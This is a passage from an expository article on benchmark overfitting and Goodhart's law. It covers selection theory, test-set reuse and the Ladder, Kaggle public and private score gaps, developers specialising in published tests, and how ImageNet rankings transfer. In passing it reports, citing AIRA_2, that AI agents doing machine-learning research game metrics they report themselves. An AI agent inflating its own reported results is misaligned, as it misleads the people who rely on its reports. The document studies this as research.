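and mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They then keep only the candidates with the highest measure, an ever smaller fraction of the whole, and work out the correlation between measure and goal among those that remain. In what they call a weak Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to zero and further selection is useless. In a strong one it becomes negative and further selection does harm.

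The result depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. If the distribution is normal, large discrepancies become rare very quickly. Range restriction still lowers the correlation with the goal towards zero, but slowly. A correlation that starts at 0.9 is still about 0.54 in the top 1% of candidates and 0.43 in the top 0.01%, and the average value of the goal keeps rising as selection tightens.

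An exponential discrepancy has a thicker tail. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and only candidates with a measure above 5 survive. A candidate with a goal of 0.9 needs a discrepancy of more than 4.1, and one with a goal of 0.2 needs more than 4.8, so a smaller share of the poor candidates survives. But with an exponential distribution, the expected overshoot is the same at any threshold, so the good and the poor survivors exceed 5 by the same amount on average. Among the survivors, a higher measure therefore no longer indicates a higher goal, and raising the threshold further leaves the average goal unchanged.

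If the discrepancy follows a power law, its tail is so thick that the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the discrepancy a candidate needed to clear the bar. The survivor with a goal of 0.2 needed a larger discrepancy than the one with 0.9, so it overshoots by more on average, and the poorer candidates now tend to have the highest measures. As the bar rises, the survivors' average goal first increases and then falls back to what it was before any selection, because the discrepancies become so large that a goal between 0 and 1 hardly affects which candidates survive.

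If the goal and the discrepancy both have power-law tails, the result depends on which tail is thicker. If the goal's is thicker, the correlation returns to 1 and hard selection works very well. If the discrepancy's is thicker, selection eventually backfires, though sometimes only when it is extreme. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the discrepancy varies only 1/256 as much as the goal, the harm appears only when they keep about one candidate in four million. Their rule of thumb for thick tails is more alarming. With a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of candidates can already be counter-productive, and keeping the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. That rule does not apply to normal discrepancies, and nobody has shown that pipeline variants behave like the thick-tailed cases.

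The independence assumption is also doubtful for pipelines. The engineer's changes to B raised its benchmark score but lowered its real performance, so the discrepancy was largest where the goal was lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a theoretical case in which this kind of dependence makes selection drive the average goal down without limit. There, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst.

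Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and add a benign case, in which the correlation between measure and goal vanishes but the goal still climbs to its maximum. They prove that this happens whenever goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, whatever the correlation between the two. Without the condition on the variances, a discrepancy that rises steeply as the goal falls can make the correlation between measure and goal negative, as with variants that trade off clean text heavily against scans. Selection then does harm from the start, even without a thick tail.

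Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. By that standard, the power-law case above is only weak, since the goal falls back to its average. They also find a strong case, in which the discrepancy is thick-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. In this example, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is thinner. So although the tail usually determines the outcome, a thicker tail is not always worse when the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other.

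*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system. The accounting firm is in a much easier position because its goal is accuracy on its own pages. It can label some of those pages and check whether accuracy on them is still rising with the score.

### What a ceiling on the score changes

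El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system in which the test underestimates how much past recommendations will change what users ask for. The measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 settings of the system, but the setting with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while another setting scores 56,539 on the goal. They don't present this as compelling evidence about real systems. Unlike in most benchmarks, a recommendation that almost exactly matches the user's taste can earn up to 100,000 points in a single round, so a few near-perfect matches can outweigh everything else.

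No page can count for that much in an accuracy. Both the benchmark score and real performance lie between 0% and 100%, so the discrepancy between them can't exceed 100 points and has no endless tail. For accuracies, the limit of selection is a perfect score, and a pipeline with a perfect score on the benchmark has read its scans and tables correctly too. Short of perfection,

real error rate ≤ (largest ratio of real share to benchmark share) × benchmark error rate

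as long as the benchmark includes every stratum and the pipeline is equally accurate on each stratum in both places. For the firm, the largest ratio is 0.50 / 0.10 = 5, for scans. A benchmark score of 93 therefore guarantees only 65% in use, but a score of 99 guarantees 95%. In this example, tuning does its damage in the middle of the range. After the six trade-offs, B has no errors left on clean text, and the engineer can raise the score further only by improving scans or tables.

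The guarantee fails if the benchmark omits a stratum. The benchmark has no handwriting, so the ratio for handwriting is infinite, and the engineer could reach a perfect score while unknowingly ruining B's reading of handwritten pages. The guarantee also fails if the firm's scans are harder than the benchmark's.

Even with a ceiling, extra selection can do harm over the range that an engineer might realistically search. A few variants with badly inflated scores are enough. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out machine-learning research, describes scores inflated by programming bugs and by agents that game metrics they report themselves.

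Suppose the variants' real accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, their benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.9 with real accuracy, and one variant in a hundred triggers a scoring bug that gives it 98% whatever it answers. If any variant triggers the bug, one that does will be selected, and on average its real accuracy is no better than the rest. With 10 variants, there is a 90% chance that none triggers the bug, and the expected gain in real accuracy over the average variant is 2.5 points. With 20 variants, the gain is 2.7 points. With 100, the chance of avoiding the bug is only 37%, and the gain drops to 1.7 points. With 300, it is 0.3. A person might be suspicious of a sudden 98%, but an automated search would keep it.

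### Using the same test set again and again

Apart from the scoring bug, all these losses would occur even if the engineer had fresh benchmark pages for every trial. Reusing one fixed test set adds another problem, because the engineer may choose settings that suit those particular pages only by chance. Seeing the score after each trial makes this worse, since the engineer can learn a little about the hidden answers from each one.

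*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that takes no skill. An attacker repeatedly submits random answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50% by luck, and takes a majority vote among them on every question. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than not, and the vote adds up these advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, a thousand random submissions should produce a score of roughly 61%, but the attacker would still get 50% on any other questions. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

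Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a rule for when to reveal a score. If a new submission beats the same team's previous best by a set margin, the team sees the new score, rounded. Otherwise it sees its previous best again, so it learns nothing from small lucky gains. A version that needs no settings uses a margin of one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. The proof relies on the fact that a score can improve by a full margin only a limited number of times, which limits how many different histories of feedback a team could exploit. The worst-case error therefore grows very slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) later reported a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

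Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's own because the contestants had hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because someone who uses a test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one is in effect already following the Ladder.

Larger studies support them. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, which supplies scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Since both parts come from the same distribution, a drop from public to private score measures overfitting separately from any mismatch. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000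 submissions. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within 2 points and roughly as likely to favour one part as the other. Five contests had larger gaps, but one wasn't split at random and the others had very small test sets, such as 90 public items or recordings from only seven people.

In two of the four largest accuracy contests, the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be greatest, had public and private scores about a point apart, and in one of those two the private score was higher. Roelofs and colleagues still find more gaps too large to attribute to chance than they would expect without overfitting, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to guard against it. They also question whether limits on reusing a test set are needed at all, but their data don't justify this doubt, because Kaggle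 restricts how often contestants may submit.

Individual cases can look worse. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. That team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. On the search benchmark MS MARCO, the system that ranked first on public queries would rank third or fourth on average on private ones, according to *MS MARCO* (2021). But there were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so much of that drop could be noise.

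Small test sets that are used to score many entries are a more serious worry. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites an admission by the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 equally able systems each had an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the best would score about 69% by luck. Real entries resemble one another and differ in ability, so the actual effect must be smaller, but with only 100 tasks it could still be large.

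AI agents can run far more trials than a human contestant. *AIRA_2* cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests for agents. In those experiments, choosing each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain is an upper limit on the loss from overfitting, because choosing by test score also picks out entries that were lucky on the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines what keeps the gap small when an agent queries the same validation set repeatedly. The idea in its title, that a solution with a short description has little room to overfit, is closely related to the counting argument behind the Ladder.

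The most striking gaps on Kaggle came from contests where the private data differed in kind from the public data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), which has not been peer reviewed, put the average difference between public and private scores at about 5 to 10% of the range of public scores. That figure is weak evidence of overfitting because it includes ordinary noise and a few terrible entries can stretch the range. The paper's two case studies are more informative. In a contest run by the trading firm Optiver, public scores became almost perfect, while private scores, which came from predicting the closing prices of hundreds of stocks after submissions had closed, improved only gradually.

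The M5 contest asked for forecasts of Walmart's sales over 28 days. Many leading teams found that multiplying their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 improved their public scores. They expected sales to rise in June as in earlier years, but the usual rise did not come in June 2016. Some teams from the public top 100 fell sharply, while others that had not scaled their forecasts rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The Ladder could not have prevented this, because the multipliers did improve the forecasts for the public period.

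## Why developers specialise in published tests

The accounting firm will use pipeline B itself, so if tuning has made B worse at reading scans, its clerks will eventually notice. A company that sells AI models has a different incentive. Buyers, journalists and investors compare models by their public scores, often before trying any of them, so a higher score can bring in money even if most users see no improvement. *Strategic Evaluation*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, starts from the premise that leaderboard results affect a developer's market position, funding and the attention it gets from regulators.

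A developer can respond to this incentive without cheating, by getting better at the published tasks. Neither secret test items nor Blum and Hardt's Ladder can prevent this, because the improvement is real. Users miss out on the work that the developer could have done on other tasks.

### A game between evaluator and developer

Truong and colleagues describe this as a game between an evaluator, who runs a benchmark, and a developer, who trains a model. A task is anything that gives the model a score, from a single prompt to a whole dataset. Each task has a weight, such as the probability that people encounter it in use, and the evaluator wants the model's weighted average performance over all tasks to be as high as possible. The evaluator and developer each have an incomplete list of tasks. Their lists may overlap, and some tasks that matter to users are on neither. The developer often knows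 of tasks that the evaluator lacks, but it doesn't know exactly what is on the evaluator's list.

In this game, the evaluator first announces how it will pick tasks and calculate the score. The developer studies these rules and trains a model. The evaluator then makes any random draw the rules call for and publishes the score, which is the developer's entire payoff.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer knows in the second step what will count, and work on anything else won't raise its score. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set can guarantee the best result for users while the evaluator's list is incomplete. For any fixed set, they take a model that does not get the top score and imagine a task outside the set at which this model does so well that it would be the best choice for users overall. The developer will still train the top scorer. This is a worst-case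 argument, so it doesn't show how much users lose in practice.

Random draws from a hidden list can change what the developer does. In an invented example, a vendor of document-reading software has 16 months of engineering time to split between clean text, tables, scans and handwriting, which matter equally to its customers. Spending x months on a task raises accuracy on it by 5 × √x points, so each month helps less than the one before. The evaluator has test pages only for clean text and tables.

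| What the vendor expects the test to contain | Gain on clean text and on tables | Gain on scans and on handwriting | Average gain for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text and tables, as published | 14.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| One hidden task: 40% chance each for clean text and tables, 10% each for the others | 13.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| One hidden task: 25% chance for each of the four | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

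If the evaluator publishes the test, the vendor spends eight months on clean text and eight on tables. If the evaluator draws the task in secret, the vendor spends four months on each of the four tasks because it doesn't know which will come up, and customers gain 10 points on average instead of 7.1. The evaluator still has no scans or handwriting, but the vendor works on them because it thinks the evaluator might have them.

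Truong and colleagues limit how much users can lose when the evaluator draws one task at random:

loss to users ≤ 4 × B × D

B is the largest difference in score that any two models could have on a single task. D is the total variation distance between the weights that matter to users and the developer's beliefs about the test. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two across all tasks. The bound holds because a developer with slightly wrong weights can misjudge any model's value to users only slightly. The developer may overrate the model it trains and underrate the best one, so the loss is at most the sum of those two errors.

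In the second row of the table, D is 0.3 and B is 20 points, the gain from spending all 16 months on one task. The bound is therefore 24 points, while the actual loss is 1.4. The bound is too loose to predict the size of a loss, but it shows that users lose nothing if the developer expects exactly the tasks that users need, in the right proportions.

Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation with more realistic tasks, based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. From the results of 48 models on 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills. They built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of them, and those 90 required only four of the skills. When the evaluator published its tasks, the benefit to users stayed below a ceiling, no matter how many it published. With hidden draws, a developer that knew of nearly all the skills and could train on enough sample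 tasks came close to the best possible result. A developer that lacked either fell well short. The skills come from real test results, but the developer's behaviour comes from the theory, so the simulation can't show that real laboratories would respond this way.

The theory makes demanding assumptions about the developer, who must know about the tasks users need and think the evaluator may know about them too. If the developer discovers that the evaluator has only clean text and tables, it returns to the behaviour in the first row of the table. Tasks that neither side has thought of get no deliberate effort under any rule. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are not always consistent or measurable.

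The simulated developer also has a fixed total amount of ability, so improving one skill means giving up some of another. Real training often improves several skills at once, so work on one kind of document may help with others. A commercial developer loses customers if its product disappoints them, whereas the developer in the game cares only about the score. Both differences suggest that the game exaggerates how narrowly real developers specialise.

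### What repeated testing gives away

A score based on one random task is too noisy for a leaderboard. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of σ, the average over k tasks has a variance of about σ²/k, so the evaluator wants a large k. But the developer sees k more of the tasks on the evaluator's list in each round.

In Truong and colleagues' model, the developer gradually replaces its first guess about the test with what it has seen of it. If N tasks exist and the evaluator has shown k of them in each of t rounds, the developer gives its observations a weight of kt / (kt + N). With 400 tasks and eight shown per week, that weight reaches one half after 50 weeks. The upper limit on the loss to users grows in proportion to the weight. The observations harm users because the evaluator's list is a biased sample of what they need, whereas a developer that learned a perfectly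 representative list would have no reason to neglect anything important.

Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't stop developers from specialising in a test. The benchmark LiveBench changes its tasks monthly and uses recent material to resist contamination, but a developer can still specialise in the kinds of task that stay the same. Evaluators have to look for kinds of task they have missed and give those more weight. They can find these by, for example, collecting complaints from users or checking which languages and formats are rare in the test.

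Truong and colleagues model an evaluator that corrects its test each round by moving a share ρ of the test's weight towards a gap, with larger gaps more likely to be found. These corrections make the developer's older observations outdated, so together its observations are never worth more than about k/ρ current ones, where k is the number of tasks revealed per round. With eight tasks per round and a correction rate of 10%, the limit is 80. In a 200-round simulation, the loss to users kept growing without corrections, but at a rate of 10% or 20% it rose at first and then fell. The loss was largest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected its list slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default. They note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

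They also offer a formula for how many tasks to reveal per round:

best k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 10% and a σ of 0.3 (30 percentage points), the formula gives an answer of two tasks. An average over two tasks would have a standard error of about 21 points, which is too large for most leaderboards. The answer is this small because the formula gives the score's variance and the loss to users equal weight. Anyone who needs to tell close competitors apart would have to give variance much more weight and accept more leakage.

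Outsiders can't check a test whose tasks are hidden. This matters less to a firm that tests vendors on its own private pages, because only that firm has to trust the result.

### Practising for the format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, looked for signs of specialisation in real models. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test in training a model, even if the model never sees a test item. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or try several data mixtures and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish this from contamination and do not consider it misconduct.

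One study tested 56 base models, which are trained to continue text but not separately trained as chat assistants, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. It compared models released before and after November 2023, because technical reports from about that time began to mention training aimed at published tests. With the same amount of computing power used in training, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

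Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the training, and some that had scored no better than random guessing improved by double digits.

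Two further experiments support this explanation. One used only older models, comparing them with copies that had received the extra practice. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. When both the originals and the copies received more practice, the lead nearly disappeared.

The other experiment changed the format of two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Under this method, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. But when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. Practice with multiple-choice questions explains this better than memorisation of the items, which should have given the newer models an advantage in the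 original format too.

Newer models may still be better despite these results, because the comparison holds computing power constant and developers have often used more of it for newer models. The correction may also teach a model some mathematics as well as the test format, just as solving 600,000 problems would teach a person. Equal scores after that much practice show that the models have similar potential, but not how they compare without the practice.

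The right comparison depends on how a firm plans to use the model. If it will fine-tune the model on its own documents, scores after equal practice are probably the better guide. If it will use the model unmodified for work in the same format as the benchmark, raw scores are more relevant, because practice with that format also helps with the work. If it will use the model unmodified on very different inputs, neither comparison measures what the firm needs.

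The correction, which is meant to make comparisons fair, can introduce a large difference of its own through the choice of training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source.

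Wang and Heckel's alternative lets the model practise on the benchmark itself. The model first trains on a single example with a known answer, to learn the format. It then tries the other questions several times each, without being given the answers, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. To check that the model wasn't just fitting those particular questions, they let models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

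In published results, versions of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been fine-tuned to reason better outscored it by about 27 points on average. After all the models had practised with the test format, that lead almost disappeared. Some of the original difference may have come from how different groups ran their tests, since the published scores were taken from earlier papers. Versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage, so practice with the format doesn't explain every gain.

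### A test for gaming across many benchmarks

If developers specialise heavily, models should do better on the benchmarks laboratories advertise than on others of similar difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found no statistically significant difference. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded the study and is one of the developers whose benchmarks it examines.

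Their method resembles the one Sun and colleagues used for single test items, but it gives one difficulty to each whole benchmark and one capability to each model:

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided the results overlap enough. The main analysis uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

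To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large AI developers had publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine optimised-for benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 onwards so that the two groups would be of similar difficulty. They then estimated each model's capability from each group separately. The two estimates need a common reference point, so one benchmark had to appear in both groups, and they repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks.

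On average, capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks. The best models in the study improved by 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals about two and a half months of progress. To test whether it could be due to chance, Ho and colleagues randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups, 100 times for each reference benchmark. The random groups produced a difference at least as large about a fifth of the time, with p-values ranging from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaging 0.22.

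With 19 benchmarks, however, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Ho and colleagues do not report its power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the differences between random groups follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 for a difference of 0.12 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counts differences in both directions or only one. For the test to detect a real difference four times out of five, that difference would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress at the frontier. The study is good evidence against a gap of several years, but it could well have missed an advantage of three or four months.

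The researchers' choice of data also makes gaming harder to find. They left out systems built for one benchmark, such as the many agent harnesses for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They counted a benchmark as optimised-for on the basis of a single published score, although the developer may have made no special effort on it. If developers optimise for common formats such as multiple choice, their models may improve on both groups of benchmarks, which a comparison between the groups can't reveal. The large effects that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the small difference here.

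Averaging over developers can also hide specialisation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies have different priorities. A buyer choosing between their models for a particular job might care more about these differences than about the average.

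Still, the result counts against taking the game literally and assuming that developers put no effort into unlisted tasks. Models did almost as well on benchmarks that no large developer had advertised. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single number per model explained an average of 81% of the variation. Much of what developers do to raise published scores evidently helps on other tasks too, at least those that someone has turned into a benchmark.

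### Work that published tests leave out

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labour market. This can reveal gaps that all the benchmarks share, which comparing them with one another can't. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to the jobs and activities in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. On 90 randomly chosen examples, the language model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

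The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, mostly programming, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Other office work gets little attention, even though much of it also happens on a computer:

| Field | Share of its tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

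A benchmark can have many tasks and still cover few kinds of work. WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks cover 8.7% of the fields of work in the researchers' classification, while GDPval's 220 tasks cover 47.8%. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of general work activities, such as analysing data. But they focus mostly on two of these activities, getting information and working with computers, which the researchers estimate account for less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. The benchmarks largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

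Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience. Programming tasks are easy to specify clearly and check automatically, whereas a manager's goals may be vague and the effects of a decision may take months to appear. This convenience could attract developers to programming tasks even without a leaderboard, because training also needs tasks with answers that a computer can check. The imbalance is therefore consistent with the game, but it doesn't prove that competition for scores was the cause.

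The number of workers in a field is also an imperfect guide to what AI systems will receive. Programmers may use agents far more than lawyers do, so a fair sample of real use might contain more programming than the labour market does. The study includes only benchmarks in which an agent acts in an interactive environment, which leaves out plain legal question-and-answer tests. The 0.3% figure measures how rarely agent benchmarks include legal work, and other kinds of test may cover it better.

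Some companies now sell expertise in the neglected professions. Mercor, founded in 2023, connects AI laboratories with specialists from hundreds of fields and runs its own benchmarks, APEX, to measure how well AI does professional work. Such benchmarks could fill some of the gaps, but Mercor supplies experts, so it stands to profit if its benchmarks show that models still lack expert knowledge.

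## How well benchmark rankings carry over to other data

Published benchmarks leave out much of the work people do, but they are still useful to a firm if the systems that do best on them also do best on the firm's own tasks. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and co-author of the Ladder paper, makes the best-known argument that this is often true in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works.

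Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including the one based on Goodhart's law. Statisticians told researchers to keep their test sets hidden, but researchers put them online and competed on them for years. In theory this should have ruined the benchmarks, yet image classifiers kept getting better. Hardt points out that a model's accuracy changes even between similar datasets, but the models mostly keep their order. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. If he is right, the accounting firm could choose the better pipeline from a public list without knowing how many of the firm's pages either one would misread.

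### ImageNet rebuilt, and ImageNet avoided

Most of the evidence comes from image classification between 2019 and 2024 and is now dated. Image classifiers sort pictures into fixed categories, a much narrower job than a language model's. Their main benchmark was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, including over a hundred kinds of dog.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether years of competition had produced more than a good fit to one set of test images. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the originals, and used only uploads from a similar period. Online workers checked the labels under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, the researchers drew 2,000 new images from the same source as the originals.

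Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order hardly changed. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and came 64th both times. The original leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so choosing the wrong one would have cost nothing. Straight lines describe the results well:

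ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Both slopes are above 1, so the better models lost less. This is evidence against overfitting, because the later and better models had been tuned more on the old test images and should have lost the most if overfitting were the cause. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images they had collected. The drop therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the old and new images, even though they had tried hard to avoid one.

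Small choices in collecting images can affect how well models perform. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, describe a version of ImageNet whose pictures were selected by caption alone. Models trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on this version. They argue that this is because ImageNet's makers looked at the pictures when selecting them, and so favoured stereotypical and overly simple ones.

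While Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried to build a dataset of the same size that was as different from it as possible. They chose 1,000 different categories, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took 1,000 pictures for each from a huge web crawl. They matched pictures to categories by caption, and nobody checked the labels. A neural network could tell whether a picture came from ImageNet or ImageNot 97% of the time.

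Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures, or neural network designs, from scratch on the new pictures. To avoid adjusting a model until it reached its expected rank, they gave every model the same tuning budget and set the rules in advance. Accuracies fell from 57–85% on ImageNet to roughly 40–60% on ImageNot, where many labels are wrong. But the nine architectures ranked in exactly the same order, and the best had about 1.5 times AlexNet's accuracy on both datasets.

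Nine models can finish in 362,880 different orders, so the overall agreement can't be luck, though the order of the closest pairs might be. When Salaudeen and Hardt repeated their training runs on CIFAR-10, most of the best models had overlapping margins of error. They also limit their claim to whether a benchmark identifies progress in model design, not whether its scores measure what a model can do.

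### Six practical tasks

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 models pretrained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies of 57% to 83%, on each of six datasets that experts had collected for a practical purpose. Four of the datasets came from popular Kaggle contests, whose winning entries show how much improvement is possible.

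Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet accuracy appeared to go with better results. Much of that trend came from the weakest models. Among those above 70% on ImageNet, little of it was left:

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 1.1 |
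| Detecting melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The gains are in points on each task's own scale from 0 to 100. Fang and colleagues count the protein and camera-trap tasks as the two where better ImageNet models helped, and find little or no progress on the other four. The relationship is loose even on those two. At most 18 of the models are above 70%, and with so few, chance could easily produce any correlation below about 0.47, which none of the six tasks reaches. The better ImageNet models were most consistently ahead on melanoma, but by very little.

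Scores on a task can stay flat as ImageNet accuracy rises simply because the task is too easy. That is probably true of the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. It isn't true of eye disease, where adding recoloured and distorted copies of the training images raised the score by about 0.03 (a score of 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians). With that and other improvements, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890. The contest's winning entry reached 0.936. Progress came from better training data and other adjustments, but a developer who looked only at ImageNet scores would have spent the time on a different model.

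For each of the six practical tasks, Fang and colleagues also averaged each model's results on the other five. This average predicted a model's rank better than ImageNet did for four of the six tasks. The exceptions were melanoma and the satellite images.

Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are sometimes less accurate on data that differs from it. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on several datasets. In these cases, improving accuracy on familiar data past some point reduces accuracy on the other data. The paper establishes that this happens, but not how often. It also suggests that earlier researchers may have missed the pattern because many of them selected models by their accuracy on familiar data, which excluded any model that had given up some of that accuracy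 to do better elsewhere. Published image classifiers may have been selected in a similar way, since developers had good reason to publish the versions with the best ImageNet scores.

### Why rankings hold in one study and not in another

The studies differ in how widely their models range in quality. A ranking that runs from AlexNet to the best model of 2022 covers a decade of progress, and almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order. Among the best models, smaller flaws in the benchmark begin to matter. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reassessed the labels of ImageNet's test images. Accuracy under the old labels closely tracked accuracy under the new ones for the weaker half of its models, but less closely for the stronger half. Some of the best models agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did, so some of the mistakes counted against them were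 errors in the old labels.

The tasks must matter as well as the range of models, because eight of ImageNot's nine architectures score above 70% on ImageNet and still kept their order on ImageNot. ImageNot, like ImageNet, has 1,000 categories and about a million varied pictures from the web. The practical tasks have 2 to 28 categories and about 3,000 to 46,000 training images, from sources such as microscopes and eye clinics. Salaudeen and Hardt suspect that ImageNet is special as a benchmark only for its scale and diversity, which ImageNot shares.

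Fang and colleagues favour a different explanation, the source of the images. In their own set-up, ImageNet accuracy predicted results on CIFAR-10 well, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten categories. Its images came from the web, as did those of all 12 datasets in an earlier study with favourable results. On a statistical measure of how much two image collections differ, the practical datasets were further from ImageNet than those 12 were.

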